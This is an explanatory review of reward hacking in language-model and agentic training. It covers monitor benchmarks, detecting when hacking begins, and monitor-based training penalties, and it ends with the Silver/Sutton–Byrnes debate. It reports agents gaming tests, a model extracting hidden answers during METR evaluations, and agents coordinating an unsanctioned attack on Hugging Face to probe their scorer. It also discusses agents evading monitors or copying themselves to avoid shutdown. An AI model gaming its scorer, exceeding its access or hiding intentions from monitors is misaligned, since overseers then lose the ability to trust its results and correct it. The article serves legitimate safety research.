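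Some of the models tested also helped to build the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol searched for candidate natural hacks before people checked them, so any hack it missed couldn't enter the set. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 checked the inserted hacks, and people settled disagreements between the two models. The benchmark may therefore underrepresent hacks that these models find hard to recognise.

### Hacking or an honest mistake?

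A score can exceed an agent's real progress because the agent gamed it or because the agent made mistakes that the scoring didn't catch. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built a task to distinguish these two causes. The agent matches orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the fraction of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can game the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking an order complete without citing any of that order's delivery records.

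Suppose there are six orders. One agent handles three correctly and removes the other three from its list. Another works on all six, gets three wrong and marks them all complete. Both score 100%, but their real progress is 50%. To tell them apart, Kezendirane replays each run in a simulator and undoes the suspected manipulation. Putting the removed orders back lowers the first agent's score to 50%. The second agent's score stays at 100% because there is no manipulation to undo. These results provide the correct labels for scoring the monitors, which never see them.

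The main test used 60 runs by a small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, including 14 hacking attempts, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Each monitor read the full log and a list of what each action had changed. One prompt named the two forbidden actions and instructed the monitor to count only those. The other defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Hacking attempts caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
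|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, named actions | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, defined by effect | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, named actions | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by effect | 9 | 1 |
| Program with two fixed rules | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made the small monitor either too suspicious or too lenient. Gemini separated hacks from honest failures better. With the effect-based prompt, its AUROC for distinguishing hacks from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, but this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93) because there were only 14 hacking attempts. The fixed rules' success is unsurprising because they closely follow the definitions behind the labels.

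Giving monitors more information didn't always help. With the named-actions prompt but no list of changes, Llama caught 10 attempts and flagged 10 honest failures. With the list, it caught three more attempts but raised twice as many false alarms. Gemini, given the same prompt, caught 10 attempts without the list and only 6 with it.

One test used a hack that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. The agent added orders from outside the task to its list and completed them, which raised the fraction of orders completed while required orders remained unfinished. Both the fixed rules and Gemini, even with the effect-based prompt, missed the hack in all 25 scripted runs, although most of Gemini's explanations mentioned the extra orders.

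When given the full log and the named-actions prompt, the small Llama monitor flagged all 25 runs and none of 25 similar honest failures. But every explanation it produced included the false claim that the agent had removed required orders. The monitor would be useful for detecting this hack, but relying on its explanations would lead a reviewer to look for the wrong thing. These results come from one artificial task, and the labels don't separate deliberate hacks from cases where a confused agent took the same action.

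### Detecting when hacking begins

A developer may also want to know when hacking began, so they can return to an earlier version of the model. This is difficult in *rubric-based training*, where a language model scores open-ended answers against written criteria, because each answer may look fine on its own. The change may show only when someone compares answers from different stages of training.

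Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created runs with a known flaw. They added a bonus to the ordinary score when an answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. Because they recorded the ordinary score separately, they could see when the two diverged. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step at which two smoothed measurements both passed a threshold:

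- the average gap between the score with the bonus and the score without it
- the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature

They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start earlier when the feature already accompanied good answers in the first 60 steps. In those cases, ordinary improvement could spread the feature before the bonus became the main reason for its spread.

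The detectors saw the prompts, answers, criteria and total scores, but not the separate score without the bonus. The researchers' own detector compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a feature that might explain the change, and narrows down when that feature spread. With its better underlying model, its estimates of when hacking began were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, compared with 198 to 420 steps for four general-purpose coding agents. Two monitors that judged each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs.

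Part of the detector's error comes from uncertainty about when the hacking began. In one run, its estimate was 82 steps late but still within the range of onsets that different thresholds gave. The comparison covers only runs where hacking occurred, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The score without the bonus also comes from a language model and may have its own flaws.

### Why the scores are not interchangeable

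These studies measure different abilities, and they don't agree on what a hack is.

| Study | What counts as a hack | Honest examples | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| RH-Detect | Whatever each original dataset labels as one | About half | Whether hacks get higher suspicion scores |
| HackBench | Gaining reward by subverting the measurement | No separate honest runs | Whether the monitor finds the right commands |
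| Kezendirane | Using either of two known ways to game the score | Failures and successes | Hacks caught and honest failures flagged |
| Wang and colleagues | A growing tendency to exploit a known bonus | Earlier training steps | Distance from the estimated onset |

Studies differ in what they count as reward hacking. RH-Detect can count a single answer padded with superlatives as a hack. In the rubric-based runs, the onset of hacking comes only once self-praising answers have become common among high-scoring ones. Kezendirane's study counts an unsuccessful attempt to game the score as a positive case, but HackBench doesn't, because its definition requires the agent to obtain reward.

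The gap between an AUROC of 0.962 in RH-Detect and an F₁ of 64.9% in HackBench doesn't measure how much harder long transcripts are, because a monitor could rank every hacked run above every honest one and still fail to identify the hacking commands. Results also depend on where the hacks came from. About 85% of the examples in RH-Detect's main test come from datasets in which researchers deliberately elicited the hacks. Kezendirane cites evidence that monitors trained on such hacks often fail on those that arise during reinforcement learning.

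### When the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

A developer can use the monitor's alarms to train the agent as well as to alert a person, by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm. This is similar to the earlier experiments that rewarded a second model for exposing deception. The monitor's alarm is a proxy for whether the agent hacked, so the reward is still a proxy after the penalty is subtracted. An agent can increase this reward by hacking less, or by hacking in ways the monitor doesn't flag.

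Accuracy measured before training therefore has the same weakness as correlation under a reference policy. It describes how well the monitor judges the agent's current behaviour, which training then changes.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested monitors by training a small language model on programming problems with a loophole in the tests. They used two kinds of realistic monitor, a language model that read the answers and a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activity. They also simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing a fixed share of them at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved useful learning at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

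The arithmetic explains why random errors can be tolerable. A correct solution earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5, so a successful hack earned 3.5 before any penalty. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time, for an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, Wong and colleagues calculated expected rewards of 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for an honest attempt. A penalty of 3 points gives both figures:

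- **Hacking:** 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- **Honest attempt:** 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work therefore earns more reward than hacking, even though the monitor sometimes penalises it by mistake. Because the monitor's errors are random, no kind of hack is safer than another, and the agent can learn to avoid the penalty only by hacking less.

A realistic monitor's errors follow patterns. Suppose a monitor always catches nine equally common kinds of hack and never catches a tenth. Its recall is also 90%, but the tenth kind earns the full 3.5 points every time. Training makes the agent use that kind more often, so the monitor's recall falls. For a monitor used in training, the distribution of errors can therefore matter more than the initial error rate.

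By the same arithmetic, a monitor must be more accurate when the task is harder. If honest attempts succeed with probability s, a monitor with random errors must be right with probability above 1 − s/2 for honesty to earn more reward on average than hacking. That threshold is 82.5% when s is 0.35 and 75% when s is 0.5. In the experiments, agents hacked less on easier problems, with or without a monitor. Without one, hacking came to dominate in all the training runs on the hardest set of problems and in 60% of those on the easiest.

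A second monitor that is not used in the reward can partly check the first, but it may not be independent of it. In three training runs, the accuracy of the language-model monitor used for the penalty fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three others not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. The experiments used one small model and known loopholes, so these effects may be larger or smaller elsewhere. None of the methods tested eliminated hacking without harming performance.

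### What the record leaves out

A monitor has the same limit as a judge who sees only part of what the agent did. It has to judge two runs alike if they leave the same record, so it can detect a hack only if the hack changes the recorded actions or results. If a cleaning robot's log reads "vacuumed the floor; no dirt visible" whether or not the robot pushed dirt under the carpet, even a more capable monitor couldn't tell the two cases apart.

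The same problem arises with software agents. A log may show that an agent ran a script and that the script reported success, but not which files it changed. Some effects appear only after the log ends, such as when someone needs a backup and finds it empty. In Kezendirane's task, replaying the actions in a simulator showed what had happened, but most real environments can't be replayed exactly, so someone has to check the results directly by lifting the carpet, inspecting the files or testing the backup.

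A monitor's record of the agent's actions may also be incomplete. Kezendirane's results assume that the monitor sees every action, but he notes that METR's 2026 test of one leading developer's monitoring found that this assumption can fail.

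## How do open, partly observed environments differ from language-model training?

A chatbot's reply records everything the chatbot did, but an agent that runs scripts and edits files can have effects that its log omits. Developers train language models for both kinds of work, often with the same learning algorithms, but the problems to be solved are different, and so are the ways a wrong reward can do damage.

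### The two problems written out

In preference training on single replies, the model receives a prompt x and writes a reply y, one token at a time. As an MDP, the problem looks like this:

- The state is the prompt plus the reply so far.
- An action appends one token.
- The next state is always the old text with the new token at the end, so everyone knows the transitions exactly.
- The reward is 0 until the reply ends, and then a single score r(x, y).
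- The discount factor is 1, so the return equals that score.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, simplify this further by treating the whole reply as one action. The episode then has only one step. Both versions give a policy the same expected return, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In either case the model maximises

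J = E[r(x, y)]

For agentic training, Zhang and colleagues use a POMDP, in which the model receives only an observation oₜ of the state sₜ at each step t. The reward function gives r_task when the agent completes the task, may give a smaller r_sub for progress at a particular step, and otherwise gives 0. The model maximises

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]

with γ below 1.

| | Single reply | Agentic training |
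|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the reply so far | Everything in the environment that matters to the task |
| What the model observes | All of the text | Tool output, messages and whatever it looks up |
| Action | The next token | Text, or a command to a tool |
| Effect of an action | Adds the token, with certainty | Can change the environment, often unpredictably |
| Reward | One score at the end | A score for completing the task, sometimes with rewards for progress |

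Zhang and colleagues assume that only commands, not text, change the environment. This is too simple for an agent that deals with people, because an email asking a colleague to delete a file can have the same result as a command that deletes it.

### A single reply has hidden facts too

Zhang and colleagues describe single-reply training as taking place "under full observations". This is true of the text but not of what the text is about. The prompt doesn't reveal whether every claim in the reply is true, or what the user really needs. Let z stand for these hidden facts. The intended reward is then R(x, z, y), and the best the model can do is maximise its expected value under a belief about z:

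Σ_z b(z | x) × R(x, z, y)

Single-reply training is therefore a POMDP with one step. The evaluator may not know z either. If she doesn't, her score depends on what she believes about z, as it did for the judges who saw only part of an agent's work.

Suppose a user asks a model how to get a coffee stain out of a carpet, which is synthetic with probability 0.6 and wool with probability 0.4. Recommending a strong cleaner earns a reward of 10 if the carpet is synthetic and −10 if it is wool, which the cleaner ruins. Recommending a gentle cleaner earns 6 on either. The expected rewards are therefore 2 and 6. The model could also ask which kind of carpet it is. If the episode ends with that question, the model earns 0 because it hasn't helped with the stain. If the conversation continues, the model can recommend the right cleaner, for an average reward of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, or 7.4 after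 subtracting 1 for the delay.

Training on single replies would teach this model not to ask questions, even though asking works better in a real conversation. A judge could reward a good question, but she would have to guess how much the answer would have helped.

Some facts are hidden both in language-model training and in training in open environments. In an open environment, an agent's actions can reveal the hidden part of the state, alter it, or hide more of it, whereas writing a reply neither uncovers nor changes the hidden facts before the score arrives.

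### What a longer run adds

#### Effects outside the grader's view

A judge who reads a reply sees the agent's whole action, even if she can't verify it, whereas a grader in agentic training usually checks only a small part of the final state. Suppose an agent has to make a program faster, and the grader runs the program's tests and times them. The agent can save time by removing a log that another team uses to investigate faults. The tests still pass and the program runs faster, so the grader doesn't detect the loss of the log.

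#### Damage that outlasts the episode

A bad draft does harm only once somebody acts on it, but a command takes effect immediately. If each step has a 0.1% chance of doing permanent damage, the chance of such damage is about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000 steps.

The reward in training can fail to reflect this risk. Developers often train agents on a copy of a computer and restore the copy after each episode. Deleting the only backup then affects the return only if the agent needs the backup before the episode ends. An agent can learn to delete backups freely and keep doing so on a machine that nobody restores.

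#### Delayed rewards

Suppose a coding agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a program and 0.1 each time a failing test starts to pass. If finishing takes 200 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the reward for finishing is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 1.34, at the start. But the agent can also break a test and repair it every two steps, which is worth about 4.27 over 200 steps. Even if the agent instead finished the program and fixed 20 failing tests along the way, its total would be less than 3.4.

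This is another form of the problem with the robot that held its mop forever. A designer can prevent it by subtracting 0.1 from the reward whenever a test stops passing. Preference training on single replies has less need for rewards of this kind, because each reply is short and is scored as soon as it ends.

#### Limited memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long run the agent has to drop or summarise earlier observations. Zhang and colleagues include memory among the abilities that agentic training can improve, but training improves memory for what affects the reward.

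Suppose an agent has to free disk space. At step 20 it learns that one folder holds the only copy of a customer's records, and at step 400 it decides what to delete. If the grader checks only how much space is free, a summary of the earlier steps that omits the warning leads to a higher score, because an agent that still has the warning will leave the folder alone. Training would then favour summaries that omit the warning, and the agent at step 400 would delete the records without any information that they mattered.

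#### Exploration

A chatbot explores by sampling different replies. It may find wording that a judge overrates, but it can't open the judge's files. An agent can explore by opening folders and testing permissions, and some of what it finds may help it cheat.

An agent can learn an exploit even if it rarely discovers it. If the agent finds the exploit in one run out of 1,000, then 10,000 training runs will contain about ten examples, and each high score makes the agent more likely to use the exploit again.

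### What a pretrained model brings

Developers usually begin both kinds of training with a model that has already learned to predict human text. Many also penalise it for moving away from that starting point, which serves as the reference policy. The model then maximises

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy behaves in some way with probability p, making the model always behave that way subtracts β × ln(1/p).

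Suppose β is 0.1 and a hack earns 1 more reward than any other behaviour. If the reference policy hacks once in a million runs, the penalty for always hacking is 1.38, which is more than the extra reward. If it hacks once in a hundred runs, the penalty is only 0.46. A model that maximises reward minus the penalty hacks in about 2% of runs in the first case and more than 99% in the second.

The penalty therefore works well against behaviour that a pretrained model would almost never produce, such as a meaningless string of words that happens to fool a reward model. In the discussion below *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, its author, Steven Byrnes, says that, as he understands it, a model trained without the penalty may print the same word over and over, which earns a high score but shows no dangerous skill. The penalty works less well against editing a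 test file, because programmers often do this and a pretrained model is therefore already likely to try it.

The penalty also compares actions, not their consequences. A command that empties a temporary folder and one that empties a customer's folder may differ by a single word. ORPO's penalty also covers states, so it could differ between the two commands, but only if someone can observe the states. Small departures also accumulate. If the new policy departs from the reference policy in 1% of steps, 87% of 200-step runs contain at least one departure.

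#### Agents that start from nothing

An agent that learns a game or controls a simulated robot often starts with random parameters. Staying close to its initial random behaviour would make it useless, so the reward has to teach it almost everything. This takes a huge number of attempts, which is one reason designers train such agents in simulators. The boat-racing agent learned to circle through the same targets by trial and error, with no prior information about races or scores.

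Pretraining text includes descriptions of tests, graders and people who cheat on them. This can help a model infer what its designer wants, but also how it is being scored.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe the earlier successes as closed problems with a single, precisely defined reward. In chess or Go, the rules that determine the winner also determine everything the designer wants from the game. Formal mathematics is similar. AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems, started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker checks every step, so the agent can't exploit a hidden one, though the formal statement may still differ from the problem a person had in mind.

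Another difference, according to Byrnes, is that a language model in pretraining learns to write as people do by reading their text, without any reward. He therefore treats friendly behaviour in today's language models as some evidence that they aren't merely pretending. He doesn't draw the same inference about an agent that learns mainly from reward, because such an agent can observe kindness without acquiring any tendency to be kind. He also sees a small but growing amount of callous behaviour in language models as reinforcement learning contributes more to their abilities.

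### Agents that investigate their scorer

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The usual measure is the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

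| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Counting cheats as failures ignores that the model might have solved the task honestly, while counting them as successes credits the model with skill it may not have. Leaving those attempts out removes all the data for several long tasks that would have been among the most informative.

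GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model that METR had tested with its ReAct agent software, which lets a model act through tools. METR says the prompts and task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. The test measured a finished model, so it can't show which rewards in training produced the cheating.

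An incident the following month gives more direct evidence of what such agents try to find out. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that required them to exploit software flaws and capture a secret "flag" as proof. They shared an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

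By the time of the attack, the agents had already worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they mistakenly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if they had clearly obtained a flag by cheating. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), they most often wrote in their reasoning that they were joining the attack to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it.

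In POMDP terms, the scoring rule was part of the hidden state. The agents formed beliefs about it and acted to learn more. They set "tripwires" to send details of the scorer back to the message board, and recruited other agents to deliberately end their own runs and trigger the tripwires. The recruited agents gave up their chance of success to get information that others could use.

These agents tested a hypothesis about how they were scored, much as Cohen expected an advanced agent to do, but they worked as a group and their initial hypothesis was false. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they valued reward for its own sake, because an agent that only wanted to pass its task would also want to know how the scorer worked. Greenblatt reports that they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

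The evidence comes from one week in July and mostly from one internal model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists among its lessons that reward hacking is common in training and evaluations.

### The "era of experience" proposal

Silver and Sutton want future agents to learn mainly from what happens when they act, over months or years, instead of from human examples and ratings. They object to *prejudgement*, in which an expert scores an action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. *Grounded rewards* come from the environment after the agent has acted. They might include the user's resting heart rate and sleep for a health assistant, or exam results for a language tutor. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by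 eating a cake and reporting whether it was good, rather than rating the recipe.

Silver and Sutton accept that no single signal of this kind would make an agent do whatever a user wants. They propose a reward function that combines many signals and changes with the user's goals and feedback. Their sketch uses a neural network, but a weighted sum shows the structure:

r = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

Each g is a measurement, such as the number of steps the user walked, and each w is its weight. The agent learns to maximise r at the lower level, while the system adjusts the weights at the upper level to improve the user's feedback, such as how satisfied she says she is. The agent could then do much of its learning independently, guided by a small amount of human feedback.

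Silver and Sutton also see safety benefits. If an agent began turning the world into paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. An agent that keeps learning could adapt to broken equipment or notice that it was upsetting people. Experiments in the physical world take time, which might slow an AI system's efforts to improve itself. But they acknowledge that long independent runs give people fewer chances to intervene, that agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret, and that nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

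#### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees that powerful agents may learn in this way, but argues that the proposed rewards would make them dangerous. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One rewarded for the user's sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for the user's Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner.

He doesn't think adjustable weights would help if every available combination rewards something harmful, and he compares the space of possible rewards to a snake pit. Here is a small version with made-up numbers:

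| Plan | Steps recorded | Sleep recorded | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coach the user | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Put the tracker on a paint shaker | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Sedate the user | 2 | 12 | −10 |

With weight w on steps and 1 − w on sleep, coaching scores 7 + w, the paint shaker 5 + 15w, and sedation 12 − 10w. Coaching beats the paint shaker only if w is below 0.14 and beats sedation only if w is above 0.45, so no weight the system could choose makes coaching the best plan.

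Including the user's feedback in the reward can break this deadlock. A user who finds her tracker on a paint shaker will complain, and if her complaints carry enough weight, coaching her will earn more reward than shaking the tracker. Silver made a similar argument on a podcast. He said a system that responded to people's distress would change course once it made too many paperclips, though he didn't claim to have a full solution. Byrnes replies that the agent could then gain reward by forcing people to give good feedback, or by changing them so that they show less distress.

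Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the agent can do and what the user can see. A fitness assistant that can only send messages cannot sedate anyone, and for such an agent a grounded reward may be a clear improvement on an expert's guess. Byrnes's claim that every option is bad applies to agents with far more power. Silver and Sutton's remedy works only if someone sees the harm while it is still reversible and can change the reward without the agent stopping her. If the harm is hidden, the remedy fails even when the agent is weak.

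Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for now. Developers train an agent, see what it does, and if they don't like the result, switch it off and change the reward. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee being switched off and plan around it. Some of the agent's plans, such as copying itself to another computer, would make any later correction useless.

#### Would reward hacking hold agents back?

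A reader replied that reward hacking may limit an agent's abilities as well as its safety. The reader argued that agents that learn to produce research papers that only look good won't become much better researchers, so developers will have to solve the problem before agents become dangerous. The reader added that programs like AlphaZero improved as much as they did partly because their games were hard to hack.

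Byrnes answered with a reward button. A developer tells an agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money is in the bank and a careful investigation has found nothing wrong. This could produce a very profitable agent, but it wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because it works only while the agent can't seize the button. It also requires an agent that can learn from rare, late rewards, and he expects developers to build such agents anyway.

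He doesn't think the button would work for AI safety research. Experts disagree about which arguments are sound, so the agent would learn to convince whoever held the button. The reader thought that checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one, and they identified this as their main disagreement. Late rewards are enough to train useful safety research if checking is easy, but if it is hard, waiting longer to press the button only helps with mistakes that eventually become visible.

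### Rewards that read the agent's thoughts

Every reward in the proposal depends only on the agent's visible actions or the state of the world. Byrnes calls such rewards *behaviorist* in *Reward Function Design* (2025) and says that they include almost every reward in the research literature.

He argues that a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying. If an agent sometimes gains by breaking a rule undetected, he expects it to learn that undetected rule-breaking is good in general. It might then behave well under observation while looking for a chance to do something much worse. This last step is a prediction about how agents generalise, so it doesn't follow from the reward alone. What an agent learns also depends on its training environments and inductive biases, as the coin-collecting agent showed.

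A *non-behaviorist* reward, R(s, a, h), depends on the internal activity h of the agent's network as well as on the state s and action a. Two runs with identical states and actions could therefore earn different rewards if the agent was planning to deceive someone in only one of them. Curiosity rewards are an existing example because they depend on what is new to the agent.

Byrnes uses human compassion as his model. Most people would refuse to press a button that kills billions of distant aliens and gives their spouse a bubble tea, even if nobody would ever find out. Byrnes argues that they would refuse because thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself unpleasant, so they can't escape the penalty by avoiding detection.

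He suggests that the brain does this with a detector that learns, while other people are physically present, which thoughts go with their being happy or hurt. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but keeps responding to those thoughts. This prevents a person from gradually learning that harm to absent people doesn't count.

A designer could train a detector on the cleaning robot's internal activity during inspections, when someone lifts the carpet to check for dirt. The detector would then stay fixed. On ordinary days, it would lower the reward whenever the robot's internal activity indicated dirt under the carpet, even if the camera showed a clean floor. Like Hibbard's reward on beliefs, this works only if the robot has information that the camera lacks.

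#### Alternatives from readers

One reader proposed a reward that needs no access to thoughts. It passes the existing reward r through a function that makes the agent averse to risk:

u(r) = 1 − e^(−αr)

Because u stays below 1 for any r, a gamble with equal chances of limitless reward and nothing is worth at most 0.5, and a guaranteed reward above 0.69/α is better. This could discourage an agent from risking a guaranteed reward on an attempt to seize power. The reader's other claim, that the function makes reward hacking easy to prevent, is too strong. The function preserves the order of guaranteed rewards, so a robot that gets 9 for sweeping dirt under the carpet and 7 for cleaning it up will still sweep it under the carpet.

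Another reader suggested that an agent could treat reward as evidence of what is valuable rather than as valuable in itself. Such an agent would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions if it thought the signal might be wrong. Byrnes replied that a reward function is whatever fills that role in the learning algorithm, and that the algorithm's details determine how the trained agent treats it. A designer who wants this caution would therefore need an algorithm that produces it.

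#### The risk of training against the detector

Penalising an agent when a detector finds a bad plan has the same weakness as penalising it for a monitor's alarms, because training may change the agent's internal activity so that the detector no longer recognises such plans. A fixed detector can't adapt to the change, but one that keeps learning from unobserved situations may gradually stop detecting the harm. Byrnes says he has no elegant solution to the problem of updating too much or too little, and that nobody yet knows how the relevant part of the brain's reward system works.

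Some developers currently avoid a related practice, training against a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting). In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR praised OpenAI for not doing this, because such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions. METR found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because OpenAI could detect and report it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to evade detection.
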